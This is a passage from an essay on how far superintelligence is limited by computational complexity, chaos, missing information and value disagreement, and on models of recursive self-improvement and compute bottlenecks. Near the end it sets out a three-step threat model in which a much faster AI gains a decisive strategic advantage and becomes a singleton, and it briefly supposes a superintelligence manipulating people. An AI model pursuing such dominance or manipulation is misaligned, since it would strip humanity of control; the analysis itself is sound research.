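| Find the shortest tour of n cities by trying them all | (n − 1)! / 2 | 20 cities | 28 cities |
| Store the exact quantum state of n electrons on a coarse grid | 1,000^n | 5 electrons | 9 electrons |

If the work grows as n^3, a computer a trillion times faster can solve a problem 10,000 times larger in the same time, because 10,000 is the cube root of a trillion. In a search through keys, each extra bit doubles the work, so the same speedup only allows for keys 40 bits longer, since 2^40 is about a trillion. Making the key 40 bits longer cancels that gain and takes almost no extra computation for the people using it. A machine that tested a trillion 128-bit keys a second would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find the right one. If it ran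 a trillion times faster, it would still need about five million years.

An exact description of a group of electrons needs a number for every combination of their possible positions. If we divide space into ten points in each of three directions, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so each additional electron multiplies the count by 1,000. The 28 electrons in a single unit of table salt would need 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

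The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues against a sudden leap to superintelligence by pointing out that computational chemistry is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s. But chemists rarely need the exact answer. The computation needed for a common approximation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a trillionfold increase in computing power, which adds four electrons to the exact calculation, multiplies the number in the approximate one by 10,000.

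### P, NP and the 2026 claims

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n^3. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution just as quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. Whether some tour of a given set of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres is an NP problem, because a computer can quickly add up the length of a proposed tour.

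Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP also contains harder problems (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NP are "NP-complete", which means that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to find values for n true-or-false variables that meet every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true".

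In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some fixed ε above zero. If ETH is true, a trillion times more computing power can never add more than 40/ε variables to the largest problem solvable in a given time. With the best general methods known before 2026, which took about 1.31^n steps, that much extra power would have added about 100 variables.

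In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues cite these results as "candidate refutations". According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo, Paturi and the long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis Ryan Williams were helping to organise an independent review. Among papers from November, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still calls the results claims, while Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) cites both preprints. Specialists therefore take the results seriously, but their acceptance in a few papers doesn't replace a completed review.

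If the proofs hold, they change much less than the word "disproved" suggests. Brunner and colleagues give the new running time as

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))),

where O hides a constant factor. If we set that constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still 97% of n. As n grows the percentage falls towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, in a simplified model, that algorithms of this type gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

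The results also don't affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Brunner and colleagues show that the results don't refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990, and that many conclusions built on ETH still follow from that hypothesis with slightly weaker numbers. The new speedup doesn't obviously extend to every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search* gives the example of problems whose solution has to form a connected network, because describing the connections takes too many extra variables.

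For about 25 years, many researchers treated the exponential time hypothesis as a safe assumption. But a better method can overturn a limit that rests on a conjecture, even on a slow computer, whereas the halting problem has been proved unsolvable.

### Why hard problems are often solvable in practice

If we find the shortest tour by trying every one, a trillion times more computing power lets us handle 28 cities instead of 20. Better methods have done far more. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest tour for a problem with 85,900 cities, which has about 10^386,500 possible tours. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found one within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

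Statements about NP-complete problems usually concern the worst case, the hardest inputs of each size. But real road maps have a lot of structure that an algorithm can use. SAT solvers routinely handle planning tasks with millions of variables and conditions, although nobody knows a method that would work for every input of that size.

Gwern lists other ways round a hard problem. A program can have a small chance of error, or give an answer that is nearly the best. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way. He ranks finding faster methods for the worst case, like those in the ETH results, last in practical importance.

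Gwern wrote the essay against the argument that complexity will keep AI close to human level. On this view, roughly, important problems are NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete ones), so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and will gain only slightly from doing so. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold has similarly argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, leaving work for people. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally hard too, and machines beat us at both. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that P ≠ NP would limit brains as much as computers, so robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

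Small advantages can also matter a great deal, as *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) concedes, even though it argues that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than us at planning. A program that finds a better chess move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of its games. A trader who could see the market five seconds further ahead could dominate it.

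The same paper tested how much extra search helps in chess. It had the program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-finished games, with limits on how many positions it could examine. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time, so the returns clearly diminish. But the test treated the result of Stockfish's longest search as the correct answer, so it couldn't reveal moves that a better kind of program would find.

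Gwern's replies work well against the claim that machines must stay near human level, but they don't show that every hard problem is easy. Cryptographers try to design codes that are hard to break on nearly every input, and a key that is 99% right is useless. An attacker does better to avoid the mathematical problem by stealing the key or tampering with the computer, as Gwern notes the US National Security Agency has done.

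### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors multiply by a factor g in each unit of time, an initial error e becomes e × g^t after t units. A forecast that is useful until the error reaches E therefore lasts for

t = log(E / e) / log(g).

Measuring the starting point m times more precisely adds log(m) / log(g) to the horizon. Each tenfold improvement in precision therefore adds the same amount of time, and a trillionfold improvement adds only 12 times that amount.

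AI Impacts works through an idealised pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with radius R and at least a distance L from the next. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance b. Because the disk is curved, that error changes the angle at which the ball meets the surface by at least b / R. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and by the time the ball has travelled a distance L, the error has grown to at least

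2 × L × b / R.

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the width of an atom (10^-10 metres) reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. We then no longer know whether the ball will hit the next one.

Measuring the ball's starting position a trillion times more precisely would let us predict about 17 more bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and 5^17 is nearly a trillion. Having a trillion times more computing power wouldn't extend the prediction at all, since the calculation for each bounce is simple geometry and the missing information is where the ball started.

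AI Impacts concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball with better than atomic precision. This overstates the quantum limit. By our calculation, the principle alone would allow predictions of about 22 bounces for a standard 80-gram pinball moving at one metre a second. The practical limit is probably closer to 12, because the atoms in the ball and disks are always vibrating. Predicting ten more bounces requires roughly ten million times more precision, so even a large correction to the physics changes the number of predictable bounces only slightly.

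Outside influences also limit prediction. *The Structure of Opacity* describes calculations by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the paths of molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions. On an ideal billiard table, the gravity of people standing nearby makes the balls' paths unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

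### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the limit of useful weather simulations at about ten days. After that, the historical average for the same place gives a better forecast. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites 2019 research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, whatever data anyone collects.

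A fixed ceiling is stricter than the logarithm, under which better measurements would keep adding days to the forecast. The ceiling exists because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds two days and each further one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain could then never exceed four days, and a trillionfold improvement, or 12 tenfold steps, would add 3.999 days.

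More recent work has questioned the two-week limit. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) used the weather that followed to work out which starting conditions would have given the best forecasts from GraphCast, an AI forecasting model. Those conditions cut errors at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But nobody could have found these conditions in advance. They also cut a different model's errors by at most 21%, which suggests that they partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. The exact limit is therefore open, though there is no sign that computing power alone could remove it.

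### Avoiding and controlling chaos

Chaos doesn't make planning impossible, since humans already plan in chaotic systems. As AI Impacts explains, professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, instead of predicting long series of bounces. The solar system is also chaotic, but errors in predicting its motion take millions of years to grow large, so engineers can still aim a spacecraft at Saturn.

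Another option is control. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An upright pendulum falls over at the slightest touch, but vibrating its base fast enough keeps it upright without anyone having to predict which way it would fall.

Knowing the odds is also often enough. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable when its exact path isn't, which is why we can say that July will be warmer than January. They add that in some systems even the statistics shift chaotically.

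Human behaviour may be partly chaotic in this way. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, although nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions. If it does, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. It could still influence them, as advertisers do without predicting what any individual will do.

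Predicting what people will do is also harder if they can read the prediction. A market forecast, for example, can move the market. If someone always reads the prediction and does the opposite, like program D in Turing's proof, no published prediction of what they will do can be right. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the prediction secret.

### Missing information

Some facts leave no trace in the available data. Suppose someone picks a ten-character password at random from upper- and lowercase letters and digits. There are about 8 × 10^17 possibilities, and studying the person's emails doesn't make any of them more likely. If the password is a pet's name, the emails could be very useful. Thinking can extract information that the data contain, but it can't add any, so n bits of data can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities.

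People disagree about how much a very fast thinker could learn from little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the optimistic case in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which a civilisation of exceptionally intelligent people receives coded pictures from the stars. The pictures arrive years apart, so scientists have time to study each one exhaustively, and they learn a great deal about the senders from very few of them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

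The main objection is that a few webcam frames can't determine the laws of physics. Three evenly spaced pictures of a falling apple give three heights, from which we can calculate one acceleration. The predictions of Newton and Einstein for a one-metre fall differ by roughly a nanometre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre, about a million times more. The frames would also look the same if they came from a video game programmed with a constant downward acceleration. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, because all these explanations fit the data equally well.

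### What the ideal learner shows

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, helps separate the two sides' claims. Genewein and colleagues describe it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. It starts with every world that a computer program could describe and favours simpler ones, using the same weights as Hutter and Legg's measure of intelligence. As it makes observations, it reduces the weight of worlds that don't fit them. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the worlds that remain plausible.

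No method of prediction is more data-efficient than this one on average across all these worlds. A simplified case, in which the world follows fixed rules and each observation is a yes or a no, shows why it learns quickly. The learner predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the total weight. If the true world's shortest program is K bits long, its weight is 2^(−K), and it never loses any. After more than K mistakes, the total weight left would be less than the true world's own weight, which is impossible. So the learner makes at most K mistakes, or 1,000 if the true world's shortest program is 1,000 bits long.

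A thousand mistakes is very few for learning all the rules of a world, which supports Yudkowsky's view that people use data wastefully. But even with unlimited computing power, AIXI still makes some mistakes, because it has to observe the world and sometimes try an action just to see what happens.

It also makes the webcam claim less surprising. AIXI would give general relativity some weight before the first frame, because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. After three frames, Newton's theory and the video game would still be possible explanations, and the simplest description that fitted the frames would have the most weight.

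No real machine can implement AIXI, because weighing every program requires determining which ones ever produce an answer, and the halting problem makes that impossible. A crude version could try all programs up to some length, but a trillion times more computing power would extend that length by only 40 bits, or about five characters of text. Practical systems therefore need better ways to find good hypotheses.

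A real AI system could also learn physics from a textbook instead of working it out from a falling apple. Missing information matters more for particular facts that someone has to check directly, such as what is inside a locked room or which mutation a patient's tumour carries.

### Questions of value

Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. People who disagree about eating fish may disagree about whether fish feel pain, and better science could bring them closer together. But they might agree on every fact and still disagree about how much the pain matters.

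Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, this disagreement has a correct answer, and a mind with billions of subjective years to think might find it. The philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that the leading moral theories would converge, like climbers on different sides of the same mountain, and such a mind might discover whether he was right.

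But reasoning needs premises, and David Hume pointed out that people can't derive a conclusion about what ought to be from facts alone. A computer can therefore check the steps of a moral argument without being able to confirm its premises. Philosophers usually test their premises against intuitions about particular cases. If those intuitions are unreliable, more thinking may only make the errors consistent with each other. Moral realists can reply that mathematicians don't prove their axioms either, and still discover a great deal.

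Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think or want. On one version of this view, what someone should do depends on what they would want if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. Computing power could help each person a great deal by tracing consequences and exposing contradictions. But two people might reflect perfectly and still want different things, and more computing power could not settle who was right because there would be no further fact to find.

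*The Structure of Opacity* makes a similar point about groups. A superintelligence could show people the trade-offs between their values and suggest ways to bargain, but it couldn't prove how to resolve a conflict between those values unless people first chose a procedure for resolving it.

Suppose three people rank three plans. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan they choose, a majority would rather have another.

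In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, the group's order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person can always get their way. A faster computer can't find such a rule, so people would have to decide which condition to give up, and that is a question of value.

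## Can faster thinking keep speeding up its own improvement?

The limits described so far apply to a mind whose speed stays the same. But a very fast mind could spend some of its time designing a faster one, which could then design the next one even sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, whether AI systems build their successors alone or only help humans build them. Good expected it to cause an intelligence explosion. The gains could also dwindle, depending on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

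### Infinite speed in four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of the loop in 1985, which Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling they run on computers that are twice as fast, so they finish the next one in a year. The one after that takes six months. The total time is

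2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

so computing speed passes every finite level before the end of the fourth year. Ord calls this singular growth.

A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings. In Solomonoff's model, the fortieth would take about a tenth of a millisecond.

Hans Moravec later showed that speed can become infinite in a finite time without doubling each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take a finite time, about 3.3 years if the first takes two years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) grows without limit, and speed never becomes infinite.

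Both models assume that research consists entirely of thinking and that each new generation takes the same amount of it. Ord objects that chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital and that manufacturers need time to build each new generation of chips.

### Returns on reinvested thought

Solomonoff's researchers become faster but not more intelligent. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each system designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, but they would work well together. Chalmers imagines machines that each need two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After four clock years, both speed and intelligence would be infinite. Without the speed gains, even a tenfold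 rise in intelligence would take 48 years.

An intelligence explosion also requires each gain to produce another of similar size, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a 10% gain allowed a system to design a successor only 5% better than itself, which designed one 2.5% better, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, grows steadily if it produces slightly more than one, and explodes if it produces far more.

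The argument for a "fizzle" is that many problems have steeply diminishing returns, like the exhaustive searches described earlier. If w units of work return log(w) units, then 1,000 units return 6.91 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting those 6.91 units raises the next return only to 6.915.

The argument for an explosion starts from human evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the previous step. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, as an AI could. The evolutionary evidence about AI is weak, because quite different things may be hard for natural selection and for engineers. Yudkowsky also describes a middle position, which he attributes to Robin Hanson. On this view, no single AI contributes much compared with the whole world economy, so growth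 rises gradually to a faster exponential.

His nuclear example shows why the size of each gain isn't enough to predict what will happen. In the first human-made reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster.

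### The growth equation

Economists usually describe the loop with the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is a measure of AI capability and dA/dt is how fast it grows. Here k is a constant, not the speed-up factor. The exponent r sets how strongly progress responds to capability. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is between 0 and 1, it grows more slowly than that. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite after a time

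t* = A₀^(1 − r) / (k × (r − 1)),

where A₀ is its starting value. Solomonoff's model is the case with r = 2, A₀ = 1 and k = 1/4 per year, for which t* is four years.

The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

- A is now the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing.
- L is the amount of research labour.
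- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If humans do the research and their number stays fixed, A can't even grow exponentially, because the exponent 1 − β is below 1. But if AI systems do it, the amount of labour depends on their efficiency. With a fixed amount of computing power C, labour is L = C × A, and the equation becomes

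dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth in this model is singular whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Small changes in λ and β can determine whether improvement speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If we swap the two values, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the fortieth alone takes over 200 years.

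Serial speed might raise λ. Two researchers may unknowingly run the same experiment, but replacing them with one researcher who thinks twice as fast removes that risk. Faster minds should therefore waste less effort than a larger number of minds, as long as they don't spend the time they save waiting for results.

Because A measures efficiency, this model describes rapid growth in AI labour rather than in intelligence. Ord considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

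### Generation time

In the growth equation, any gain in A speeds up research at once. But nobody can use an improvement until the new model is trained or the new chip is built. Ord calls the clock time for one trip round this feedback loop the generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the feedback gets louder in steps because sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap.

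Singular growth is impossible if the generation time is fixed, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount to A. For example, if each round adds A², A grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. If the feedback were instantaneous, A would become infinite in a finite time.

Infinitely many rounds would have to fit into a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the amounts that they add to capability. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if

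T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite total, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit.

Growth can be singular only if the total time for all the rounds is finite, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, about 270 million rounds fit into the first 20 years, but the total time has no limit, so growth can't be singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and growth is singular even if each round adds only 1/n to A.

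The rounds of this second process take about 100 years in total, and A grows very slowly for most of that time. We can use the theorem to work out whether growth eventually becomes infinite, but not how fast A grows in any particular decade.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software around a model, but that software is only a small part of the system, so the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

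If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, long-run growth depends on how much each round adds. A fixed amount per round gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth, which Ord finds quite plausible. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

To see how much a minimum time per round matters, we added one to Solomonoff's model. Each round doubles computing speed, and the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on until they reach the minimum.

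| Minimum time per doubling | Time for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|
| None | just under 4 years |
| One day | 4.1 years |
| One month | 6.8 years |
| Six months | 22 years |
| One year | 41 years |

If each doubling takes at least one month, the first five take 3.9 years and the other 35 take 35 months. Speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4,000 every year. With a minimum of one day, the result is almost the same as Solomonoff's, although Ord's theorem puts the two in different classes. Ord's distinction therefore matters most if the minimum is at least several weeks. For a single mind, the ceiling we calculated earlier, about 300 million times human speed, would end the process after 28 doublings whatever the minimum.

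### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines the minimum generation time with an upper limit on capability to describe how an explosion might unfold.

1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the usual rate.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so capability grows faster than exponentially.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Capability still grows exponentially, but at a much higher rate than before.
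4. Capability approaches its limit and levels off.

Progress could stop far short of what physics allows, at the best possible silicon chip or neural network, or because the available data lack information that a system needs. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to make progress level off in an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, but they note that nobody knows when these frictions will begin to matter for AI research.

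During the second phase, it would be hard to tell how the process will end. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05 × t²), with t in months. It would be finite at every date, even though the rising growth rate might suggest otherwise. Singular growth depends on the whole course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out.

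METR's time horizon can also be a misleading measure. It could become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model still couldn't learn new skills efficiently or do original work. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would show more directly how much further the loop could speed up.

He doesn't conclude that slower growth would be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

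### Does research run out of computing power?

AIs doing research need computers both to think and to test their ideas. If experiments take up most of the available computing power, adding more or faster researchers may achieve little. How much they achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, computing becomes a weak link that limits progress, like the weak links in the economy.

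Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth in a loop that improves only software. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as before. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

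One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

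But experiments also take more computing power as models grow, because researchers need to test some ideas at close to full size. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of large experiments a company could run instead of its total computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

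Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing that each company used to train its models. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of computing. With one alternative method, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1, though not by a clear margin. They nevertheless describe all their checks as giving similar results.

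### Slow corporations

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed the "slow corporations" thought experiment, which appeals to intuition. It describes an AI company with as much computing power as a real one, but with fewer, less able and far slower researchers. Most people would expect this company to make much less progress. If slower researchers would reduce progress that much, faster ones should presumably increase it a lot. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why today's researchers happen to work at just the speed where further gains in speed stop mattering.

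We can test this with the formula that Whitfill and Wu use. Suppose that thinking (L) and computing (K) start out equally important, and measure both relative to today. The rate of progress is then

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L). The table leaves computing unchanged and varies only the speed of the researchers.

| σ | Researchers 50 times slower | Researchers 50 times faster |
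|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | progress 26 times slower | progress 2 times faster |
| 1 | 7 times slower | 7 times faster |
| 2.58 | 2.7 times slower | 19 times faster |

Slowing researchers down and speeding them up have effects of equal size only when σ is 1. If slower researchers would be disastrous, that best fits a low σ, and faster researchers help least when σ is low. So the intuition about the slow company gives little support to the conclusion.

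Today's speed might be special because companies choose how much to spend on researchers and on computing, and they have little reason to buy far more of either than the other can use. They may therefore already be close to the point where more thinking alone stops helping much. But very fast researchers wouldn't have to work as people do now. They could plan each experiment more carefully or learn more from small ones, which would raise σ. We can't tell from the thought experiment how far they could take this.

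### How much research does AI do now?

Most of the evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and that each person now produces eight times as much code.

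OpenAI has published similar figures. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows the median OpenAI researcher's AI spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much the companies use AI and how much code it writes, not how much faster their research has become. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

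Outside tests are less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected their work on both questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the judges were unusually well qualified, having spent months on the same problems, but that the test covered only five runs across the two papers.

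METR also tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimates that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000, but agents have made only small contributions so far.

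In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest why useful agents might not lead to lasting acceleration. They compare an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. It saves a lot of work at first, but people still have to pick the rest. A better robot would reach higher, so lasting acceleration depends on whether agents become able to make harder improvements faster than the easy ones run out.

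### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to combine such figures into a single test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. In their model it would if

a × b × c > 1,

where a is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, b is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and c is how much capability rises with better algorithms.

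They set a to 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate c at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop would then sustain itself if b were above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

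To estimate the actual figure, they take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey and assume that AI made almost no difference in February 2025. Models have gained 16 points since then, so

b = log(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. The product a × b × c is then 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. If the true gain were only twofold, b would be about 4%.

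Other plausible inputs reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year rather than three. If research effort still triples, a rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the fourfold gain would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each would be worth 17%, above even the original threshold. But research effort may recently have grown faster than they assume, which would lower a. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

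Even a loop that passed the test might pass it only for a while. AI agents may improve some parts of a system much more than others, and by Amdahl's law the parts they improved least would then limit the overall improvement. Agents may also be best at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, so AI systems could improve rapidly at designing algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

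Money could keep the loop going when better software isn't enough. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train and run the next models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower. Its generation time would also be longer, because companies have to build factories and data centres.

In a note on the paper, two co-authors from METR (2026) call the calculation a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

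Some industry leaders think the intelligence explosion has already begun. In *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". He can't mean singular growth in Ord's sense, because no present measurement could confirm it. Axios also notes that humans still choose the research goals and check the results.

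In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because AI systems could do all the research and still make progress at a steady pace if new ideas were hard enough to find.

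## Would a much faster mind dominate the transition?

If AI does speed up its own improvement, one project may have a very fast mind before anyone else does. If its lead were large enough to prevail over all its rivals combined, the project would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. If it used that advantage to become the only power able to make decisions for the whole world, it would be what he calls a singleton. The argument that speed could lead to a singleton has three steps.

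1. A mind that thinks much faster than its rivals gains years of thinking time in a few months.
2. It turns that time into better plans and technology.
3. Its lead becomes decisive before anyone else can catch up or intervene.

### What a head start is worth

The table shows how much subjective time a lead provides.

| Speed-up factor k | One-week lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 months | 10 years |
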